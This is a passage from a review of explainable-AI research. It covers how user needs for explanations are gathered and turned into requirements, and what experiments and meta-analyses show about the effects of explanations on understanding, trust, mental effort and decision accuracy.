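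None of these proportions is a good guide to chatbots, or to AI agents that carry out tasks for a user. A chatbot has few menus, so questions about navigation should matter less, and users may care more about an answer's sources or how certain it is. A designer whom Liao and colleagues interviewed suggested that explanations could also tell chatbot users what kinds of things they can ask. When an agent sends messages or buys things, people may want to know the reason for an action and what will happen if they approve it. Only six of the 315 needs in the 2023 survey fall into its subcategory for the consequences of an action. For example, one person wondered whether messages would arrive once a contact had unblocked them. Such questions could become much more common with software that acts by itself, though surveys of ordinary programs can't establish that.

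### Complaints in app stores

People write app reviews without a researcher asking them anything, which removes one source of bias. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), Unterbusch and colleagues analysed 1,730 reviews of eight apps and found 77 cases that met their definition of an explanation need. They separated primary concerns, where the need for an explanation is the user's only issue, from secondary ones, where the user has another problem that an explanation cannot solve. For example, knowing why an app keeps crashing may reduce the user's frustration, but the app still needs fixing.

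*Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* is based on a much larger set of reviews, 4,495 in total. Of these, 2,185 express at least one need for explanation, 1,457 explicitly and 728 implicitly. This proportion can't be generalized to all app reviews, because the researchers selected the set from a pool of 90,000 using rules designed to include plenty of both kinds.

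In the same work, the labels a review received depended partly on who coded it. The taxonomy gives each need four labels, covering any reference to time (such as an update), any unexpected behaviour, the feature and the part of the system concerned. When two researchers independently labelled 104 reviews with an early version, they agreed on about 75% of the individual labels but on all four labels for only 35 reviews. The team had deliberately chosen these reviews and used the disagreements to improve the categories, so agreement may now be better. Small differences between categories may still be an unreliable basis for a development team's priorities.

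App reviews have a different bias from surveys. Droste and colleagues point out that writing a review takes some effort, so major frustrations are likely to be overrepresented. Researchers also usually cannot ask an app reviewer to clarify an ambiguous complaint. Reviews come from people who use an app, so they contain little from decision subjects such as loan applicants, who may never see the system that assessed them.

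### From a complaint to a requirement

Suppose a driver leaves this review of a navigation app: "Since the update it takes me through the town centre. Makes no sense." The driver does not ask a question but is clearly surprised, so a researcher would probably record an implicit need for an explanation of unexpected system behaviour. In the question bank, this need corresponds to a "why not" question: why did the app not choose the usual route?

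The next step is to write down the need together with its purpose. A driver who gets an unfamiliar route needs to know why the app prefers it to decide whether to follow it. Someone in the company then has to find the answer. *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (2025) describes this step in a case study with a maker of navigation apps. Software filters the reviews for needs and sorts them, requirements engineers check the results, and interviews within the company identify who can supply the explanation. In the invented example of the driver, the routing team might say that the update made the app account for roadworks.

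The team must also decide how to respond. In the 2026 workflow by Obaidi and colleagues, it can reply to the user, explain something within the app, or change the system so that the need does not arise. A reply would help only this driver. Changing the system might mean showing the usual route as an alternative, which could be better if the driver really wants the old route back. The review is too short to show whether this is the case, so an engineer would do well to ask some other drivers.

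If the team chooses an explanation in the app, a first draft might be "The system must explain its routes clearly." A tester could not check this, because it does not state which routes need explaining, when the explanation should appear or what counts as clear. A better version would be:

"If the suggested route differs from the one the driver took on the last three trips to the same destination, the app must display the main reason for the difference before the trip starts."

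A tester can now create a driver with three identical trips, add roadworks to the usual route and see whether the reason appears. They can then remove the roadworks and see whether the app returns to the usual route. If it doesn't, the roadworks were not the reason, or not the only one, and the explanation was misleading even though it appeared on time.

Obaidi and colleagues list ten properties of a well-written requirement, such as having a single interpretation, covering only one thing and being verifiable. They derived the list from earlier literature, interviews with three developers and a survey of 20 practitioners. The list omits correctness, which the practitioners also ranked highly, because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement matches what users need.

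Language models can help write requirements and explanations from app reviews, but the current evidence comes from old models. In Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025), *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, four requirements engineers wrote requirements for 58 reviews of Spotify, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote another set. Eight other engineers, who did not know which was which, chose the human version 296 times and the model's 168 times, mostly for relevance and correctness. When 14 end users compared the explanations written to meet these requirements, they chose the human version 447 times and the model's 365 times, but agreed very little with one another.

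The 2026 workflow gives the model a smaller role. An engineer remains in charge while GPT-4o-mini drafts a requirement, checks it against the ten properties and suggests corrections. Six practitioners took an average of 1 minute 25 seconds per requirement with this tool and 1 minute 51 seconds without it, but they all wrote the manual requirements first, so practice may explain part of the saving. Eighteen developers saw no significant difference in quality between the two sets. One of the tool's weakest requirements called for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand, but did not identify which parts were confusing. A newer model would probably write better prose, but it could not add that detail because the reviewer never mentioned it.

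### Stated wishes and actual use

The main objection to all this work is that users' answers depend on how researchers ask, and may not predict which explanations users will use. The number of needs identified varies widely between methods. The table below uses figures that Burgath and colleagues compiled from studies that used the same five categories.

| Method | Needs per person | What it can easily miss |
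|---|---|---|
| Online survey | About 2 | Needs that people have forgotten since they used the software |
| Focus group | 5 in 54 minutes; 10 in 60 minutes | Needs that people do not raise in front of others |
| Interview | 12 in 34 minutes | Needs that neither person thinks of |
| Use case tables | 12 in about 45 minutes | Needs caused by the layout, which the text does not show |

These studies involved different people and products, so the rows are only roughly comparable. A 2025 study by Obaidi and others allows a fairer comparison because it used interviews, focus groups and surveys in one industrial setting. They report that interviews produced the largest number of distinct needs for the time each participant spent. Surveys collected the most needs in total, but with more repetition. When the researchers showed people a list of categories after letting them answer freely, the number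 and variety of needs increased.

This increase is hard to interpret because the list may have reminded people of real problems or led them to invent some. The same doubt applies to the use case study, in which people knew the five categories in advance and were asked to write down needs. Some of them evidently felt obliged to write something, since 20 of the 173 remarks contained no need, and one of these was just "very good". Burgath and colleagues say that future work should test whether the needs people report while reading also arise when they use the software.

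The two surveys provide some evidence that prompting has a limited effect on the kinds of need people report. In 2023 participants answered open questions without seeing any categories, while in 2024 they saw an example of each category. The examples could have raised the shares of privacy and domain knowledge, but both barely changed, with privacy going from 7.3% to 6.7% and domain knowledge from 8.6% to 9.2%. Participants also reported fewer needs each in 2024, about 2.5 compared with 3.8 in 2023. The surveys had different participants, and the second asked follow-up questions about every need, which may have discouraged people from listing more. Still, the results suggest that designers can trust the broad ranking of needs from such surveys more than the totals.

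Recording needs as they arise would avoid much of the problem. Deters and colleagues gave people a system that offered explanations at every point and tracked which ones they requested. Because opening an explanation takes time and attention, people are less likely to accept one just because a researcher offers it. But someone has to write every explanation in advance, which is impractical for a large system. The group also tried to detect needs from physical signals such as skin conductance and blood flow. In *Identifying Explanation Needs*, they call some results promising but conclude that the method is not yet reliable.

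*Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) proposes saving effort by looking for signs of confusion in ordinary usage data. The study's 66 participants described what they did and felt when they needed an explanation. From their answers, the researchers compiled a catalogue of indicators: 17 in user behaviour, eight in system events such as errors or long loading times, and 14 in emotions or physical reactions. The most common behaviour was going back and forth between screens, which participants mentioned 44 times. Others abandoned a task or repeated the same action.

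Such indicators would pick up some kinds of need far better than others. Participants described a recognisable behaviour for over 80% of the needs about interaction and about 90% of those about system behaviour, but for below 30% of those about domain knowledge and only one in 11 of those about privacy and security. Someone who worries about where an app sends their data may keep using it normally, so a product team that relied on usage data alone could conclude that its users had no questions about privacy.

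The catalogue also comes from people's memories of their own behaviour, so it does not yet provide independent evidence against the objection. Deters and colleagues did not check the indicators against real usage data, and false alarms seem likely, since a shopper comparing two products goes back and forth between screens without needing an explanation. They suggest using the indicators with prototypes, then interviewing people about the moments when the indicators appeared. People should find it easier to answer questions about a particular event from a few minutes earlier than a general question about which explanations they would like.

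## Experiments on perception: understanding, trust and mental effort

Interviews and surveys can show which explanations people want, but experiments are needed to find out how an explanation affects their understanding of a system, their trust in it and the effort they put into a task. Reinhard and colleagues reviewed 107 such experiments in a 2026 article in *Information Systems Frontiers*. They summarise the results in words without pooling them, so the review is a better guide to which effects can occur than to how large or common they are.

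### From explanation to consequence

Reinhard and colleagues organize the experiments by a sequence of four steps, taken from a model in psychology. The first is the stimulus, which here is the explanation and its format. The stimulus affects the person's perceptions, such as how clear the explanation or how trustworthy the system seems. Perceptions lead to a response, such as accepting the system's advice, and responses have consequences, such as more accurate decisions or faster work.

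For example, a loan clerk reads that the model recommended refusal because the applicant has two outstanding loans. The clerk finds the reason sensible, trusts the model a little more and accepts the recommendation, and the bank avoids a bad loan. But any of these steps can fail. The clerk could understand the reason and still reject it, or accept a recommendation that was wrong. Expertise and task difficulty also affect each step.

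Reinhard and colleagues divide perceptions into judgements of the explanation and judgements of the system. An explanation can improve one and worsen the other. Suppose it shows a bank clerk that the model penalised an applicant for living in a particular street. The clerk may find the explanation clear and conclude from it that the model is poor. If the bank asked only for an overall satisfaction rating, it would not know whether to rewrite the explanation or fix the model.

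The separation also helps explain some puzzling results. For example, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) found that explanations affected trust only indirectly, because people who thought the justification was good and the system transparent also trusted it more.

Schauer's literature review, *In the Eyes of the User*, describes perceptions as leading to behaviour and performance. This is plausible, but experiments provide much stronger evidence that explanations affect perceptions than that perceptions affect behaviour or performance. Experimenters can randomly choose who sees an explanation, but not who trusts the system. If participants who trust the system accept more of its advice, trust may be the cause, or something else, such as a general enthusiasm for technology, may explain both. Reinhard and colleagues say they do not mean to imply direct causation between the parts of their framework.

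### Results by kind of explanation

The table below summarises the main findings that Reinhard and colleagues report for each kind of explanation. Experiments that tested several kinds count more than once.

| Kind of explanation | Experiments | Encouraging results | Failures and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this result | 74 | People found the system more informative and trustworthy, and had a better idea of how it worked | Some experiments found no significant effect; in one, people felt less in control |
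| Similar cases or alternatives | 23 | Examples did better than feature attributions in one comparison | Alternatives harmed the decisions of people who were very uncertain |
| Confidence score | 17 | Can help people judge when to trust the system | Did not improve understanding |
| How the system works in general | 16 | The review singles out none | High mental effort; in one experiment, people came to doubt the system's consistency |
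| How to get another result (counterfactual) | 14 | People rated it as explaining more than a baseline did | More mental effort than similar cases |
| Why not another result | 11 | Can help people compare recommendations | People preferred "why" explanations as a justification for advice |

The table cannot show which kind of explanation is best. Explanations of why a result occurred have the most successes, but researchers have tested them far more often than any other kind. The category for similar cases is particularly mixed because Reinhard and colleagues include both past cases and alternative solutions in it. Showing a doctor three similar patients is different from showing three other possible diagnoses, and the harm to uncertain users came from the alternative solutions.

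Some of the explanations that failed may still be useful. Rader and colleagues (2018) found that explaining how a system worked could make people doubt its consistency, which is a good result if the system really was inconsistent. Cramer and colleagues (2008) found that a confidence score in an art recommender did not improve understanding, but a loan clerk may still be able to use a score of 68% to decide which cases deserve a second look.

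Differences in format make the comparison even harder. A "why" explanation may be a sentence in one experiment and a bar chart in another, so an apparent difference between two kinds of explanation could arise because one was a good sentence and the other a confusing chart. Reinhard and colleagues found few experiments that examined both kind and format. In one study they cite, on detecting fake news, plain-language summaries were more effective than graphs. Experiments on combinations of explanations are also rare, although real products often show, for example, a confidence score next to a list of reasons.

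*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) gives no clearer answer on whether explanations are better than none. It reviews 77 user studies from 73 papers, all about systems that support decisions using text or tables of data. Of the studies that made this comparison, some found that explanations helped, some found no benefit, and the rest found that explanations improved only some outcomes, helped only certain users, or worked only in certain formats.

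### Felt and tested understanding

People can feel that they understand a system without being able to predict what it will do, and the reverse also happens. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an experiment on 199 participants. The researchers trained a simple model on 100 invented graduate school applicants, whom two members of the team had sorted into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept. Participants then tried to learn how the model made its decisions.

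The team built four interfaces, each either "white-box" or "black-box" and either interactive or static. The white-box versions used a coloured bar to show how much each of an applicant's 15 attributes added to the decision, while the black-box versions showed only the attributes and the decision. In the interactive versions, participants could change an attribute, such as a test score, and see whether the decision changed. In the static versions, they could only browse a fixed set of applicants.

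Cheng and colleagues measured understanding by quizzing participants and by asking them how well they understood. The quiz asked participants to predict decisions and say how changes to an application would alter those decisions. Some questions left attributes unnamed so that general knowledge of university admissions wouldn't help.

| Compared with | Quiz score | Self-reported understanding | Trust |
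|---|---|---|---|
| White-box instead of black-box | Higher | No improvement | No effect |
| Interactive instead of static | Higher | Higher | No effect |

People learned something from seeing the model's inner workings, but they did not feel that they understood it better. From the self-reports alone, Cheng and colleagues would have concluded that the white-box display was useless. Reinhard and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that white-box explanations do not improve understanding, but that is true only of the self-reports.

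Trust did not depend on the interface or on how well participants understood the model, which counts against the idea that explanations increase trust by increasing understanding. However, the experiment used a simple model that adds up weighted attributes, and the participants had no application at stake. An applicant who learned that the model had underrated their best grade might well trust it less.

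People can also feel that they understand a system when its explanation is poor. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) varied how faithfully explanations reflected the workings of a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. When the classifier was 97% accurate, people rated their understanding at 3.9 on average with faithful explanations and 3.7 with unfaithful ones. The standard deviation was 0.9 in both groups, so the standardised difference is only about 0.2. The feeling of understanding evidently depended little on whether the explanation was true to the model.

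Psychologists describe a related tendency, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. *Theorizing Explanations* (Herz and Klesel, 2026), a review of 44 studies with human participants, names this illusion as a promising theory that researchers on explainable AI have underused. Before relying on a clerk's statement that an explanation is clear, a bank could therefore do a quick check by showing the clerk a slightly different application and asking what the model would recommend.

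Such tests can also measure memory instead of understanding. Some experiments ask people to recall an explanation, but a clerk can remember that two running loans led to the refusal without knowing what the model would decide if the applicant had only one. Understanding an explanation also requires knowledge of the subject, according to an argument by Wang and Yin (2021) that Reinhard and colleagues cite. An explanation that raised quiz scores among doctors may therefore do little for patients.

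### Mental effort

Fifteen of the 107 experiments measured mental effort, mostly with questionnaires and occasionally with eye-tracking or memory tests. Abdul and colleagues (2020) found a trade-off between how much mental effort an explanation takes and how accurate it is. If a loan model uses eleven facts, for example, an explanation that mentions only two is easier to read but omits part of the reason. In the study of fake news, adding information to make the system more transparent left people feeling overloaded.

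The extra effort does not always mean extra time. In the experiment on university admissions, people took longer with the interactive versions, which also improved comprehension more. But in a 2023 study by Herm, people took longest when they had no explanation, perhaps because they had to work out for themselves whether the system's answer made sense.

The results for different kinds of explanation fit this trade-off fairly well. Herm found that general accounts of how a system works affected mental effort the most, and that counterfactuals required more effort than similar cases. A counterfactual requires people to imagine a hypothetical application and compare it with the real one.

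Low mental effort is not a good goal in itself. If a bank clerk feels no strain because they glance at the explanation and approve whatever the model recommends, their review adds nothing. Ratings of effort are useful mainly alongside a test of what the person learned or decided.

### The sense of control

People often ask for control, but explanations do not reliably make them feel they have it. Rader and colleagues found that explaining why a system had produced a result could reduce perceived control. This may be because someone who learns why a system did something can also learn that they cannot change it. For example, an applicant who is told that they were refused partly because of a short credit history cannot quickly lengthen it.

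Giving people real influence over a system can also reduce their trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), some participants could correct a system that detected objects in images, and others could only watch it. The experimenters also varied whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over several rounds. People who could correct the system trusted it significantly less, and whether they could correct it accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The change in accuracy had no detectable effect on trust.

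Participants who saw the system's accuracy rise agreed more strongly that it was updating correctly than those who saw no change (a standardised difference of about 0.7). So people could notice that their feedback seemed to work and still trust the system less. Perhaps correcting errors made them more aware of how many there were. If so, the lower trust might be healthy, but adding a feedback button would not reassure a company's customers.

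### Trust and accuracy

Of the 107 experiments, 51 measured trust, more than any other perception. Reinhard and colleagues report that explanations often increased trust, but several experiments found no effect and a few found a decrease. Explanations were especially likely to leave trust unchanged or reduce it when the model's accuracy was low or medium. This may be because explanations sometimes helped people notice that a model was bad.

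Accuracy can affect trust more than explanations do. The 2019 experiments on explanation fidelity compared classifiers that were right 3%, 76% or 97% of the time. The researchers scored trust by how people changed their answers towards the classifier's. Every version of the 97% classifier, whatever its explanations, scored above every version of the 76% one, and the 3% versions came last. When people rated their trust in the 97% classifier directly, the average rating was 2.7 with both faithful and unfaithful explanations.

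In the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues (2019), a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected their trust in it. The effect of the stated accuracy depended on the observed accuracy. A clerk who is told that a model is 95% accurate has good reason to trust it less after seeing it make three obvious mistakes in a morning.

Seeing a machine's stated accuracy can also make people rely on it more, even when the figure gives them no reason to. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people judged whether texts were deceptive with the help of a machine's predictions. They followed the predictions more often when they saw any statement of the machine's accuracy, even one of 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Higher figures had a larger effect. When the researchers also expressed the 50% as a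 frequency, the effect almost disappeared, so people may not have understood the percentage.

The effect did not appear in every experiment. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which also concerned deceptive texts, guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust in the machine. But people trusted its correct predictions more than its incorrect ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, which is more useful than a general rise in trust.

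### A pooled correlation between explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 to answer that question. Their random-effects model gave an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. Another passage in the paper gives the result as 0.194, with an interval from 0.174 to 0.210, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

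A correlation of 0.196 is weak on the scale that Atf and Lewis use, although they call it moderate in one place and weak in another. Squaring it gives 0.038, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust. If both followed bell-shaped curves, about 56% of the users who found their system more explainable than average would also have above-average trust, compared with 50% if explainability and trust were unrelated.

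The studies' results also varied considerably (I² = 78%). Atf and Lewis report a between-study variance of 0.009, which means that most of the true correlations should lie between almost zero and nearly 0.4. In some settings explainability may be unrelated to trust, while in others the relationship is moderate.

Atf and Lewis report no analysis of moderators, meaning study characteristics that might explain the differences between settings. They only count the studies by type. For example, 30 used general-purpose methods such as SHAP, 25 used models that people can interpret directly, and 20 used visualisation techniques. They do not compare the correlations across these groups, so the meta-analysis gives no reason to choose one method over another.

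"Explainability" is also a broad category here. The 90 studies include 18 on designing interfaces for explanations, 22 on transparency and reducing bias, and 17 on data governance and ethics. Atf and Lewis treat explainability as a single variable but do not say how they measured it across such different work. Trust is equally broad, because they deliberately include trust that comes from selective information as well as trust that people form after getting all the relevant facts. A bank would produce the first kind if it showed applicants only the cases its model had judged well. Thirty of the 90 studies measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation, although the selection rules excluded qualitative studies without statistics. It is unclear how these studies contributed a correlation.

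Even a precise correlation would not show that adding explanations raises trust. People who already trust a system may be more inclined to call it explainable. A careful company may produce both a more accurate model and a better explanation, and customers may trust the model because it is accurate. Some people also rate everything highly.

The correlation between understanding and trust can be misleading. In the experiment by Cramer and colleagues, people who felt they understood the art recommender better also trusted it more, but making the recommender more transparent did not raise trust. In the admissions experiment, interactive displays improved both self-reported and tested understanding without affecting trust.

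People may trust a system for reasons other than its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped to create a tool for calculating their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the data and calculations, but it had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a company seeking a profit.

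### Why more trust is not always better

In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2025) review the theory of trust and experiments on it, and describe the evidence that explanations increase trust as mixed or inconclusive. They also question whether increasing trust should be the goal. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, which is justified if the system is trustworthy, but people often trust systems that are not.

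In the 2023 preprint of the article, Visser and colleagues define appropriate reliance as relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. People can fail at this through disuse, which is ignoring correct advice, or overtrust (overreliance, in behavioural terms), which is following wrong advice. An explanation that simply makes people more willing to follow advice reduces disuse but increases overtrust.

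Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and a clerk accepts 70% of them without being able to tell which are wrong. The clerk then accepts 56 right recommendations and 14 wrong ones. The bank tries out two explanations:

| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
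| Revealing explanation | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 |

Both explanations help the clerk accept more good advice. The persuasive one could easily produce the higher trust rating, because it gives the clerk fewer reasons for doubt. It would also improve the clerk's decisions overall, since this model is usually right, but the clerk would correct almost none of the model's mistakes. The next section examines how often real explanations have either effect.

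Visser and colleagues suggest treating distrust as a separate dimension, not as the low end of trust. In their view, trust involves expecting something good from the system, and distrust involves expecting harm and watching for it. A single scale from "no trust" to "complete trust" cannot show that someone has high levels of both. A clerk with little of either may ignore the model because it seems pointless. A clerk with a lot of both would use it for every application and check its reasons carefully, which is roughly what a bank should want.

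Visser and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested this idea and that most work on distrust restates common sense. People may also be able to stay vigilant without any special attitude of distrust, if they know how often the model fails and in what kinds of cases.

They also give a reason to doubt many of the trust ratings. According to a widely used theory from organisational psychology, trust matters only when a person is vulnerable and something is at risk. Someone who judges invented loan applications for a small payment has little to lose if the model is wrong. Their answers may express mild confidence in the model, which may not resemble the trust of a clerk whose job depends on the decisions.

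### What users value in an explanation

Two recent reviews mainly record what researchers chose to measure, rather than what effects they found. Kim and colleagues identified 30 measured qualities in the 77 studies they reviewed. Eleven concern the explanation itself, such as whether it is understandable, sufficient or something the user can act on. Seventeen concern the experience of working with the system, and two concern performance. The most common were trust in the system (46 studies), understanding of the system (31), satisfaction with the explanation (22) and performance on the task (20). Kim and colleagues point out that their search favoured the first two, because it looked for abstracts containing words such as "trust" and "understandable".

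*On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 user studies and also finds that they often measure trust. Only 26 of the studies asked people how useful or satisfying the explanation was. The others could have shown that people liked a system, but not whether the explanation contributed. Mangold and colleagues also derive goals for designers from the research questions in the papers. For people with little experience of AI, the goals are responsible use, acceptance and a good user experience, while for people who use machine learning in their work they are collaboration and better performance. Mangold and colleagues concede that goals derived this way may seem relevant to developers without being crucial to users.

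Experiments that vary one feature of an explanation show more clearly what people value. Reinhard and colleagues describe a study in which Förster and others (2020) compared explanations that differed in length, relevance, coherence and generality. People most appreciated concrete, coherent and relevant explanations. For film recommendations, Musto and colleagues (2021) found that effective justifications were long and summarised the key information, which is another reason to doubt that shorter explanations are always better. In a 2024 study by Schröppel and Förster, people found personalised explanations more helpful.

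What counts as relevant depends on the user's work. Kim and colleagues describe interviews about two financial systems that gave users a score and the factors that contributed most to it. Credit assessors did not mention needing anything that tied the factors together, probably because their work already consists of checking factors one at a time. Fraud investigators said the list was not enough, because they had to combine the factors into a plausible account of how somebody might have committed the fraud.

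## Experiments on decisions: accuracy and reliance

How useful explanations appear depends on what experimenters compare them with. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People working alone got 58% right, those who saw an AI's answers with explanations written by experts got 68.5%, and those who saw the AI's answers with only a confidence score got 69.5%. The explanations therefore improved on working alone but seem to have added nothing to the AI's advice. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) report these figures as part of a larger pool in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

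Comparing people who get AI advice with explanations to people working alone can help a bank decide whether to give its clerks an AI system. A bank that already has a system and is considering adding explanations needs a comparison with people who get AI advice alone.

### How much explanations add

Haag made both comparisons. The last four rows of the table translate the estimates into more familiar terms.

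| | Explained AI advice against no help | Explained AI advice against AI advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,589 | 7,706 |
| Results pooled | 38 | 68 |
| SMD (95% confidence interval) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Heterogeneity (I²) | 86% | 50% |
| Chance that a random person with explanations outscores a random person without | 64% | 53% |
| Gain if scores have a standard deviation of 5 points | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |
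| Gain if it is 10 points | 5.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Gain if it is 15 points | 7.8 points | 1.4 points |

A standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person who saw explanations has a 64% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen person in the comparison group. A 50% chance would mean that explanations made no difference. The 64% is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below 0.37, which is the SMD divided by √2. The division is needed because the difference between two random people's scores varies more than one person's score does. The calculation assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

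The gain in percentage points is the SMD multiplied by the standard deviation. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pooled, the standard deviation was mostly between 5 and 15 points. If it were 10, a clerk judging 100 applications would get about five more right with explained advice than without help, but only about one more than with the same advice unexplained. One more correct decision per 100 could still be worthwhile for a bank that handles many thousands of applications, if reading the explanations takes little time.

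The smaller estimate does not depend on any one study, since leaving out each in turn gives values between 0.08 and 0.10. Haag also removed the five results that fitted worst, which left the estimate at 0.10 and cut I² from 50% to 15%. Haag concludes that a few unusual conditions caused most of the disagreement. This is plausible, but removing the most discrepant results will always make the rest look more consistent. In the comparison with no help, removing three such results lowered the estimate to 0.40, and I² stayed at 84%.

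### Why the true gain may be smaller

Studies with a higher risk of bias found larger gains over AI advice alone.

| Studies | SMD | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 0.02 |
| High risk | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | below 0.01 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 | 0.06 |

The figures for studies with some concerns are inconsistent. The 95% interval includes zero, so the p-value should be above 0.05 (about 0.14 for this interval), but the reported value is 0.02. If that p-value is correct, the interval should run from about 0.02 to 0.20. Haag's comparison with no help has a similar error. The table gives a p-value below 0.001 beside an interval that includes zero, while the text gives 0.06.

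The overall pattern remains despite these errors, and the difference between the three groups is significant (p = 0.02). But only four studies had a high risk of bias, and in the comparison with no help, the low-risk studies found the larger effect. The safest estimate is probably 0.07, which excludes the high-risk studies. It is compatible with no gain, and with a gain of up to about 1.5 percentage points if the standard deviation is 10.

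The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Compared with AI advice alone, the estimated effect was 0.11 for feature attribution (0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for example-based explanations (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the first is significant, but this does not show that designers should prefer feature attribution, because the intervals for the other two also include 0.11 and a direct test found no significant difference between the three (p = 0.49).

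All of these estimates apply to classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan. They may not hold when people estimate a quantity, such as the value of a house, or rank a list of candidates. Haag also left out experiments that showed explanations only after each task, to help people with later ones, so the estimates could miss improvements in later decisions. Haag did not analyse decision time or mental effort.

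### An earlier estimate

Schemmer and colleagues got similar results from the nine articles they could use in February 2022. AI advice with explanations outperformed no help by 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) and AI advice alone by 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30). The two meta-analyses are not independent, because some of the same articles are in Haag's pool. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, while Haag allowed them in the group with AI advice alone. Both meta-analyses found that adding explanations to AI advice had a small average effect.

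The earlier work also gives a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar experiment would probably fall. For explanations against AI advice alone, it ran from −0.59 to 0.74. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a new system's explanations could make people anywhere from about six points less accurate to about seven points more accurate. The average is therefore a poor guide to how explanations will affect accuracy in a particular bank.

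The type of data may explain some of this variation. Compared with no help, AI advice with explanations had an effect size of 0.72 in tasks with text and 0.01 in tasks with tables of data. But the results for tables came from only two articles, and both included the difficult task of predicting whether a defendant would reoffend.

### When the model would do better alone

Even if explained advice helps clerks, the bank might get more decisions right by using the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined this using 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (SMD 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (SMD −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

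The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Across all the experiments, the combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when people were better alone, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. One research team ran the same experiment with several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

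Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of whether the AI explained its advice, and they suggest that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations. This is weaker evidence than Haag's because they compared different experiments, which also differed in their tasks and participants, while Haag compared people with and without explanations within the same experiment.

This limitation also applies to a newer, more favourable result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). Experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). But those experiments may also have had better models or more suitable tasks, and the team describes the analysis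 as exploratory.

### How explanations cause overreliance

Average accuracy does not show whether people can tell good advice from bad. For that, experimenters have to count four outcomes separately.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct decision | Underreliance, or disuse |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | The person avoids the error |

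When there are only two options, these outcomes determine accuracy:

accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

Suppose a model is right in 80% of loan cases, and a clerk follows 75% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. The clerk decides correctly by following right recommendations or rejecting wrong ones, so the clerk's accuracy is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50%, or 70%. Now suppose the bank adds an explanation that raises both rates by ten points, to 85% and 60%. Accuracy rises to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40%, or 76%, although the clerk now catches 40% of the model's errors instead of 50%.

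In general, raising both rates by the same amount changes accuracy by (2q − 1) times that amount. The ten-point rise would add six points with a model that is right 80% of the time, two points with one that is right 60% of the time, and nothing with one that is right half the time. The same persuasive explanation can therefore look good in one experiment and useless in another. It could even lower the accuracy of a clerk who is better than the model, because such a clerk already agrees with most of its right recommendations and extra persuasion would mainly change their mind when the model is wrong.

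Explanations do seem to persuade in this way. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made people more accurate, but mainly by making them follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the car's photos and from its specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

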